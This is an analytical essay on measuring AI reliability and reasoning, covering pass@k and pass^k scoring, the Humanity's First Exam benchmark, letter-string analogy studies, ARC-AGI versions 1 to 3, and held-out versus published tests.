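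A perfect score at this level is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system solves n independent problems without an error, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation that is slightly too high for small n. Twenty correct additions are compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 14 percent, and 300 with up to 1 percent. Additions take very little effort to generate and mark, so there is little reason to stop at twenty.

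### Scoring repeated attempts

Two measures cover repeated attempts at a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k are right. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because its designers thought pass@k was suited to tasks like coding, where automatic tests can check the result. One good attempt in ten is useful there because the tests can identify it. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent gets only one attempt, and nobody screens out mistakes.

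To estimate either figure, a tester runs the task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number of right answers, c. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k things from n. *CodeGen* (2022) gives the standard formula for pass@k, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives the one for pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

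The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one right answer, and the second gives the share that contain only right answers. A tester then averages the result over all the tasks.

Raising the success rate, c/n, to the power k is simpler, but with few attempts it overestimates pass^k on average. With five right answers out of six, it gives (5/6)^4, or 48 percent, for pass^4, while the formula above gives 33 percent. The estimate is biased because raising a noisy success rate to a power increases the lucky results more than it reduces the unlucky ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the simple method consistently underestimates pass@k, by an amount that depends on n, so two groups that ran different numbers of attempts couldn't compare their scores fairly.

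With six attempts and k = 4, there are 15 possible groups of four, and the formulas give:

| Right out of 6 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A model that gets a task right three times in six has a perfect pass@4 and a pass^4 of zero, which is why a lenient score like pass@4 stops separating models so early on easy tasks.

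### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built their exam around the strict measure. They began with widely shared social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models, then wrote new starting prompts, which they call seeds, based on the abilities involved. Each seed had to pass a filter on model failures in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple to explain (simplicity), that it could be solved with common sense or perception alone (relatability), and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd (shock value). This produced 321 seeds.

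The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Of these families, 79 include pictures and the other 57 are text only. Only three families cover arithmetic, through sums and money problems, compared with 13 on following awkward instructions about what to leave out or how to format an answer.

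Google DeepMind ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, with no system prompt, web search or code. The main score, *family pass^4*, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four prompts four times. Since the attempts are separate, the natural estimate is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values.

Suppose a model gets the four prompts in one family right 6, 6, 6 and 5 times out of 6. That is 23 right answers out of 24, or 95.8 percent. The pass^4 values are 1, 1, 1 and 1/3, so the family scores 1/3. The single wrong answer removes two-thirds of the credit because four attempts chosen at random from the six will include the wrong one two times in three. With one wrong answer on each of two prompts, the score would be 1/9.

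A score for one family is therefore very noisy, and only the average over many families is informative. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that DeepMind calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole families 10,000 times. Families are the right unit to resample because a model that fails one prompt is likely to fail others in the same family. With 136 families, the margin of error on an average score near 92 percent should still be roughly 4 or 5 points either way, so models a few points apart on the leaderboard may not really differ.

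These are some of the published scores:

| Model | Right on a single try | Family pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five | 96–98% (range) | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 96–98% (range) | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 73.7% |
| Lowest of the 18 | – | 18.6% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, the last of the top five, is about as accurate as Astra on a single try, but it fails more than twice as many families under the strict score.

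### Errors in a few places

The strict scores are much higher than one would expect from the single-try scores. If a model had a 97 percent chance of getting each answer right, and its errors were independent, its chance of getting 16 right in a row would be 0.97^16, or about 61 percent. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent. For Astra, the same calculation gives 70 percent, but its actual strict score was 92.4 percent.

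The gap means that the errors cluster. A model does most tasks perfectly and gets a few of them wrong again and again.

The scoring rule lets us estimate roughly how few families contained errors. Astra lost 7.6 percent of the credit for 136 families, equivalent to about 10.3 whole families. If DeepMind uses the product estimate above, a family with one or more wrong answers loses at least two-thirds of its credit, so at most 15 families can have contained an error (10.3 ÷ (2/3) ≈ 15.5). Astra got all 24 answers right in the other 121 or more. If errors had occurred independently at the same overall rate, only about 80 families would have been free of them.

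Asking such a model again works well for random slips but poorly for tasks it nearly always gets wrong. But a developer who finds the dozen or so families of such tasks can route them to a person and trust the model on the rest far more than a 97.8 percent success rate would justify.

It also qualifies a common argument about long chains of work. Rojas points out that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps, because small errors compound. At 97 percent per step, the chance of completing every step correctly falls below one half at 23 steps. That is correct if each step is a new task drawn at random from the exam. But if a job repeats the same kind of step 23 times, such as copying totals from one type of invoice, the model will probably either finish nearly every time or keep failing, depending almost entirely on whether that kind of step is one it tends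 to get wrong.

### How people did

Faisal reports that four people independently answered the exam's seed questions. The final set contains only seeds that at least three of them answered correctly. The four averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt.

This average is lower than one might expect for questions promoted as easy for people. If it covers the final set, all four raters were right on about 63 percent of the seeds, and one rater was wrong on each of the rest. The average is also lower than the leading models' 96 to 98 percent. The comparison is loose, because the models answered the variations as well as the seeds, but it doesn't support the idea that people beat these models on a single try.

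We can't tell from these figures whether people are more *consistent*. If a person had a 90.8 percent chance of getting each answer right and the errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row only 21 percent of the time. But people's errors surely cluster, and many would be slips of attention that a second look would catch. The true figure could be anywhere in a wide range, so 92.4 percent can't be called above or below human level.

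Giving people all 16 attempts wouldn't work, since they would remember their answers. A fairer comparison would give each person the four variations once each, spread among other tasks in a long session, and count how often all four answers were right. This result would be compared with a model's score for one attempt at each variation.

Four raters are also too few to establish human viability for any single question. If only half of all adults could do a task, at least three of four raters would get it right about 31 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues describe the exam as covering tasks that a majority of people can complete, which accurately reflects what the filter can support and is a weaker claim than "nearly every adult can do it".

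### Why pictures cause most of the failures

Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. In Faisal's breakdown, these include mistakes about position, direction or a path through the picture (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (another 23 percent).

The exam leans toward pictures, which come with 58 percent of its prompts, so some excess is to be expected. Adjusting for that, a prompt with a picture still produced wrong answers at about twice the rate of a text prompt, or more. (The ratio would be higher if some of the errors that weren't about perception also occurred on picture prompts.)

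*Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024) had already found this weakness. It tested four leading models on drawings of simple shapes, asking whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed or which letter in a word was circled. The models averaged under 60 percent. Knowledge of the world was no help because the drawings contained nothing to recognize or interpret. Models can often name what is in a photograph from its general character, but these tasks depended on exact position.

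Kelly and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning helps a model. It helped far less with visual perception than with text and rule-based tasks on symbols. A likely explanation is that extra reasoning works on whatever the model has already taken from the picture. Someone who forgets a carry can find the mistake by redoing the sum, but a model whose internal version of a picture merges two overlapping mugs into one will still count one mug after reasoning for longer.

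If that is right, looking again should help more than thinking longer. One way to look again is to crop and enlarge parts of the picture, but the exam's ban on code prevents the model from doing this. In the Korean exam test, Claude received the file's formulas as garbled text and got them right after converting the pages to images. The free version of the search tool Perplexity left two questions unanswered, one with a chart and one with the graph of a function, because it could not reliably recover the visual information. DeepMind's ban makes sense for a test of the model alone, but a company choosing a system to read delivery notes should test it with the tools it will have on the job.

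A test battery should include a version in words of each picture task. For example, if the picture shows a path through a grid, the version in words lists the moves. A model that fails with the picture but succeeds with the list has a problem with seeing. If it fails both, the tester should look at how it keeps track of directions.

### Are these just curiosities?

A skeptic could say that the exam collects isolated, embarrassing failures, because the idea came from viral posts, at least one model had to have failed each seed, and reviewers had to find the failure shocking. One public example asks for the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, a task that is not part of anyone's job. The public contest that Google launched alongside the exam invites more questions that models still get wrong, so later versions will have the same slant. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test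 scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, adds that easy questions are a narrow part of what people ask chatbots, and that a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles a messy research question or a long coding task.

As a complaint about the number, this is right: questions picked in this way can't show how often everyday requests go wrong.

The case for easy tests is that dependable work requires getting simple tasks right consistently, and an average over ordinary requests can hide failures on them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares language models with web services, whose engineers count the nines in the percentage of time a service is running, so "five nines" means 99.999 percent. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues argue that tests on which models score almost perfectly conceal differences in reliability at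 this level. In a million requests, a system at 99.9 percent fails 1,000 times and one at 99.999 percent fails 10 times, but on a test of a few hundred questions both would probably answer everything correctly.

But mathematics is a counterexample to Rojas's suggestion that a model that can't reliably solve simple problems is unlikely to be trusted with complicated ones. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent advances by AI models includes a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A proof checker rejects every wrong step, so the result is sound even if the model fails a hundred times first. For work like this, a model needs to succeed only once in many attempts, so pass@k is the right measure.

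Failures on easy tasks matter because people are least likely to check for them. An accountant will go over a model's tax argument line by line and never think to confirm that it read a 3 as a 3. The shock value rule is useful in this respect because it picks out failures that people find absurd and so won't be watching for.

The exam is good at finding such failures, but a team that wants to know how often they occur needs a different sample. It could choose a thousand real price labels or delivery notes at random and run each several times. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, takes about ten million runs. Humanity's First Exam collects 3,264 answers from each model. That is enough to find a weak spot, but even if every answer were right and independent of the others, they would barely establish 99.9% reliability.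 A program can generate and mark ten million additions, but someone has to photograph the labels and write the answer key, so testers won't be able to establish as high a reliability for reading as for addition.

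## The hard levels: analogy and learning unseen rules

At the hard levels of a test battery, a system has to find a rule in a few examples and apply it to something new. These tasks are harder to mark than addition problems, which each have one right answer, because two sensible people can find different rules in the same examples.

### One example, several rules

If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl. They take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But other rules also turn abc into abd, and they give different answers for ijk.

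| Possible rule | ijk becomes | xyz becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the last letter one place along | ijl | No answer, or xya |
| Change the last letter to d | ijd | xyd |
| Change every c to d | ijk | xyz |
| Write abd, whatever the string | abd | abd |

None of these answers is a plain error like 58 + 36 = 84. But people prefer ijl because "the next letter" is a relation that applies to other strings, while d is the letter that happened to appear in the example.

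The string xyz is harder because z has no next letter. One person might go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya. Another might notice that xyz is at the end of the alphabet, as abc is at the beginning, and reverse the change by moving the first letter back one place to get wyz. That answer doesn't follow from any rule in the table and is arguably the best one.

If the answer key accepts only ijl, the test partly measures agreement with the majority. In the invented results for PQR above, 12 adults in 100 answered PQD, and a strict key would mark them wrong even though their rule fits the example. A second example removes most of the doubt about which rule is intended. If mno also becomes mnp, the rule can't be to change the last letter to d (which would give mnd), to change every c to d (which would leave mno unchanged) or to write abd. But a second example also makes the task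 easier, and choosing among plausible rules is part of what makes analogy interesting. A test-maker who wants to keep that choice can ask for the rule as well as the answer and give credit when the two agree, though someone then has to read the explanations.

### Copycat

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, trace letter-string analogies to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 1984. Hofstadter and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell later built Copycat, a program that solved such analogies.

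Copycat started with the order of the alphabet and a small network of concepts, such as "successor", "first", "last" and "opposite". Many small pieces of code examined parts of the strings and proposed links or groups, such as a, b and c forming a run of successors. The program chose which piece to run next partly at random, favoring those that fitted the concepts already in use. A number called the temperature measured how well the links and groups fitted together. When the fit was poor, the choices were close to random, and as it improved, the program settled on one reading of the problem. It then wrote a rule for the example, adapted it to the new string and gave its answer.

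Because of the randomness, Copycat could answer ijl on one run and ijd on the next. Hofstadter and Mitchell ran it many times on each problem and looked at the spread of its answers, which suits a task with several defensible answers better than a single mark does. They also deliberately left out the step from z back to a, so the program got stuck on xyz and had to look for another way to describe the problem, which occasionally led it to wyz.

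Copycat could only solve letter-string analogies, and its makers had written all its concepts by hand, so nobody took its answers as a sign of general ability. Language models can do much more, but they have learned from so much text that a good answer to the abc problem may reflect familiarity more than reasoning.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems they tried. They used four kinds of problem, including letter strings.

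The obvious objection is that the alphabet appears in order all over the internet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore tested GPT-3 and people on letter strings with the alphabet in a random order and with some rules that skipped a letter, so that abc would become abe. If the new alphabet begins r g m x b k t, then r g m becomes r g x, because x comes after m, and x b k becomes x b t. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer x b l. People still did well on the changed problems, but GPT-3 did not.

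Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. (Melanie Mitchell also built Copycat.) They tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ordinary alphabet, shuffled alphabets and an alphabet of symbols. For the simplest kind of problem alone, they collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from the GPT models. When the alphabet changed, accuracy fell further for the models than for people.

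A model might fail such a problem because it hasn't understood the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell checked for this by showing the models each alphabet and asking which letter came before or after a given one. The models usually answered correctly, so they had the information they needed but couldn't use it reliably in an analogy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that difficulty with counting caused the failures. To find the letter two places after k in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate k and count forward. When they let GPT-4 count by running code, it solved the shuffled problems roughly as well as people did. Without code, it did about as badly as its critics had found.

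This reply works best for rules that skip a letter. When a rule needs only the next letter, there is little to count, and Lewis and Mitchell's check showed that the models could usually name that letter. A better check would ask for the letter two places along whenever the rule requires it. It is also debatable whether code gave GPT-4 an unfair advantage, since people could run a finger along the alphabet on the screen. A battery can avoid this argument by reporting scores with and without code separately, as with arithmetic.

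Stevenson and colleagues gave very simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults, and ran four models (Claude 3.5, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) 55 times each. The people and the models all did the problems in the Latin alphabet, in the Greek alphabet, which the children didn't know, and in an invented list of symbols. The children and adults carried the skill over to the new alphabets, but the models did not. The 55 runs show how much one model's answers vary, so they aren't comparable to a sample of 55 people, and four models are a small sample of what language models can do.

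All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their failures don't show how current models perform. The method is still useful because a program can shuffle the alphabet in a new way for every test. Suppose a system scores 95 percent with the ordinary alphabet and 60 percent with shuffled ones, while people score 90 and 85. On the ordinary problems alone, the system would look better than people, but its 35-point drop, compared with 5 for people, shows that much of its success depended on the familiar alphabet.

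### No analogies in Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam doesn't show which simple analogies current models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues list structural analogy ("A is to B as C is to D") among their 23 sub-abilities, but the finished exam has no families for it.

The exam includes no analogies, although its starting prompts covered all 23 sub-abilities and at least one model had failed each prompt. The analogies must therefore have dropped out later, perhaps when four people checked the prompts. That check is more likely to remove analogies than sums, because a person who finds a different good rule counts as wrong. Or newer models may have stopped failing the analogies. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Either way, a high score on the exam is no evidence that a model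 can handle analogies.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles on a grid

The ARC-AGI series gives a fuller picture of the models of 2025 and 2026. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so a test should use tasks that nobody can practice. LeGris and colleagues tested people on the first version's public puzzles.

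Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. In every pair, the same unknown rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to make every object fall as if under gravity. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This is in effect an analogy with extra examples to narrow down the rule. The puzzles assume only ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

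The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how scores rose on the first version of the test. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by trying many combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later, the best competition score was 53.5 percent, from systems that trained further on each puzzle's own examples during the test. Language models that answered straight away did poorly throughout. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles.

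Version 1 of the test no longer separates the best models. In ARC Prize's table of results, ten entries between June and November 2026 all score 98.5 percent on it.

Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. Solving a puzzle may take several steps, require applying one rule after another, or involve reading a shape as a symbol for what to do elsewhere in the grid. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, up from about 30 on version 1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and that at least two solved it. As with version 1, that doesn't mean most people would solve it. On version 1, two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the hidden puzzles, far above the averages for LeGris and colleagues' much larger sample on the public ones.

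Version 2 stayed difficult for a much shorter time. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In version 3, released in March 2026, the solver has to gather evidence, whereas the older puzzles provided all of it at the start. Each task is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo and the ability to click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. With no explanation of the controls or how to win, the player has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess the goal and then plan a way to reach it.

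The designers kept the games free of letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Beyond the first level, random play should win no more than once in 10,000 tries. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

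The designers tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and it was kept only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The final set has 135 games, 25 of them public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of those are for testing companies' models, and half are for the foundation's yearly competition.

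### Counting moves

A system gets credit on version 3 for solving a level in few moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rule at launch. The score for a level is the number of human moves divided by the number of AI moves, squared, and it can't go above 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 moves:

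| AI moves | Human ÷ AI | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.25 | 100% (capped) |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

Without the squaring, 20 moves would earn 50 percent and 100 moves 10 percent. The foundation squares the ratio so that a system can't collect many points by trying everything. To save money, it also stops a model that has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. The last row of the table therefore wouldn't occur in an official run, because the model would run out of moves and score nothing.

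By April the foundation had changed the rule. It now ranks the people who finished a level and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the two in the middle. Suppose ten people finish a level in 8, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 40 moves. The human number was 10 under the launch rule and is 16 under the new one, so an AI that takes 20 moves goes from 25 to 64 percent. The new rule also gives a little extra credit for beating people. (The published formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132 percent for a level, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115.)

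Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score, the second two-fifteenths, and so on up to five-fifteenths. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40 percent, while one that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people earns only 25 percent.

This makes very low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished the first level of every five-level game in about 3.7 times as many moves as people, and got no further, would score about 0.5 percent. So would a model that played the first level as well as people in one game out of thirteen and failed everything else.

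It also makes "humans score 100 percent" a misleading comparison. That figure means at least two people in ten finished each game. The blogger Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 percent, but the scoring rule makes this unlikely for an average first-time player. The ten invented players above would average 80 percent if the foundation scored them against their own middle player and capped each score at 100 percent. That average is for players who all finished, and many people in the real tests didn't.

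### From half a percent to 100 percent

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt, telling it only that it was playing a game and should try to win. It provided no tools, and each model's reply on one turn carried over to the next. This arrangement became the Standard harness, in which a model keeps the notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. In September, the foundation added the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

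| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four | Standard | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
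| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on December 4. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI disputes the 7.8 percent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

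Comparing scores in the table without checking the harness is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent over those two months, which is still an enormous gain.

The other 37 points came from letting the same model keep its reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none, so memory between moves mattered far more than the amount of reasoning on each one. People in the tests could remember everything they had seen and thought since the first move, so the Provider Adapter matches the human conditions more closely than the Standard harness does. The Standard harness allows a more even comparison between companies.

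Adapter results are already too close to rank the best models. The December results also included the competition, in which entrants' systems run offline on games that only the foundation and a few partners have seen. Tufa Labs won on version 3 with 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. On version 2, the best offline score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent.

### Does the rise show general reasoning?

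In the spring, when every model scored below 1 percent, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He made this prediction before the scores rose, so it deserves more weight than an explanation found afterward. The scores also came from hidden games, which the designers had made unlike the public ones.

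The ARC Prize Foundation reviewed records of 160 runs from the spring for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Models often noticed what a single move did but failed to combine these facts. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

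The models also drew bad analogies. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, they repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for classics such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks.

By the summer, models were behaving differently. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. These methods suggest that the models were figuring out how a new game works, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

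Still, a high score on an ARC test doesn't require general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC puzzles and can do nothing else. After about four hours of work on one chip, it solved 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles of version 1, with two attempts at each. LeGris and colleagues' participants averaged 60.2 percent on the same puzzles, also with two attempts. The model scored only about 17 percent on version 2.

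Version 3 has a similar weakness. The program that won a trial competition in the summer of 2025 learned which moves would change the picture and searched for a way to win largely by informed trial and error. It scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the full test a year later, though the games were different.

A specialized harness can also greatly raise a model's score on one game and not help at all on another. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game with software that Duke University researchers had built around it. On another, it scored 0 with or without the software. The foundation therefore keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard. A general model's score is better evidence of general reasoning than a specialized program's, provided that its developer didn't specialize the model during training.

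A different test gives some reason to doubt that proviso. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On ARC-AGI-3, it had led Fable-class models by about ten points and improved far more over Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5 percent. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, which Anthropic could have done once ARC-AGI-3's format was public. If so, part of Opus 5's jump to 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 came from skill at that type of game.

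That doesn't explain the whole rise. Skill at a type of game is more general than skill at one game, and models improved in other fields over the same months. Faisal reports that the foundation connects the ARC results to advances in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In the foundation's view, both depend on the ability to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

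But games and computer-checked proofs both give exact feedback, which most work does not. A game shows when a level is complete, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. The foundation argued in its paper on version 3 that reasoning models can automate a field when they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. ARC-AGI-3 removes most of the need for knowledge but keeps the exact feedback. Near-perfect scores therefore show that the best models can learn unfamiliar systems with fixed rules and a definite goal, and do so in fewer moves than most people. The scores are much weaker evidence that models can run a negotiation, where the other side's rules change and there is no clear signal that a stage is complete. ARC Prize takes a similar view of Astra's result, calling it meaningful progress toward generalization but not AGI, and noting that the games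 are closed-ended and always respond to a move in the same way.

The scores also measure efficiency only in moves, which the foundation uses as a stand-in for time, computing and everything else a solver uses up. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 test games once. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, which comes to about $20 a game at most. The model was still far from learning a skill as cheaply as a person does.

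The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. These tasks may be harder to mark than to write. Letter-string problems can have several good answers, such as wyz, but the games in version 3 avoided that difficulty because a player either wins a level or doesn't. The new tasks may again have several good answers, and the designers would then have to decide which ones get full marks.

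## Tests known in advance and tests held back

How much a score proves depends on what a system's developers knew about the test beforehand. Guanghan Ning raised this kind of doubt about Claude Opus 5. He suggested that training on games similar to the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games would explain the pattern of results, but not that Anthropic had seen the hidden games themselves.

### What a pass or a fail proves

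In an invented example, a team tests systems on two sets of sign photos, one it published a year ago and a new one that no outsider has seen. Half of the systems can read signs, and some of the others learned the published answers in training.

| | Fresh photos | Published photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of systems that can read signs that pass | 95% | 99% |
| Share of systems that can't read signs that pass | 5% | 60% |
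| Chance that a system that passes can read signs | 95% | 62% |
| Chance that a system that fails can't read signs | 95% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Of 100 systems of each kind, 99 readers and 60 non-readers pass on the published photos, so 99 of the 159 passes (62 percent) are genuine. One reader and 40 non-readers fail, so 40 of the 41 failures are genuine.

A baseline test is good at finding faults, provided the tester has checked that any photo in the task reached the system. It also detects lost skills. If a model got 300 out of 300 on a fixed set of additions in March and gets 285 after an update in June, practice can't explain the drop. Because the tasks are public, another lab can reproduce the result and anyone can look for mistakes in the answer key.

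A team that claims its system can read signs it has never encountered needs a held-out evaluation. That takes more work, since someone has to keep writing new tasks, and outsiders have to take a lot on trust. *Navital Gym* (2026), from a company that tests AI agents on Indian workflows, reports results on 321 public tasks. It mentions 181 private ones but gives no scores for them and doesn't explain how the company built them. A reader can't tell whether the private tasks are harder than the public ones, or how many have wrong answers.

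### Four degrees of advance knowledge

A test can be hidden in some respects and not in others. For a test of reading signs, developers might know any of the following:

| What developers know | For example | How they can prepare | What a high score supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ability | There will be a test of reading in photos | Improve reading in general | The system can read many kinds of photo |
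| The format | One sign per photo, answer in capitals | Make thousands of similar photos | It can read signs presented this way |
| Sample tasks | 20 of the 100 photos | Also copy the samples' fonts, angles and tricks | It can read signs like the samples |
| The exact tasks | All 100 photos | Memorize the answers | It gets these 100 photos right |

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines *system-centric generalization* as a system's ability to handle situations it hasn't met before, and *developer-aware generalization* as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. In the 1960s, for example, Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY, which solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. A puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans knew the type of puzzle and had built in a method for it. In Chollet's view, the developer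 is the one solving the problems in such a case.

He therefore argues that a battery should consist of tasks unknown to both. Adding more tests doesn't help if developers know all of them, because they can prepare for each one.

This standard is very hard to maintain. The models that took ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026 came close to meeting it, although a preview had revealed a few of the games the previous summer. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, so the company could have known everything about the test except the hidden games.

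In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much practice on a format helps with hidden tasks. In their puzzles, the player draws a path across a grid and must discover the hidden rules that make a path valid. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 22 public games and then tested it on 17 private ones with different rules. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700.

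Practice on the format more than doubled the score, though it remained very low. The model also gained an average of 4.1 points (95 percent range 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests, which included breaking ciphers and choosing informative experiments. So a score that rose through practice on similar tasks may reflect real improvement, but it will usually overstate how much the model has improved at anything else. The same training did not help a smaller model.

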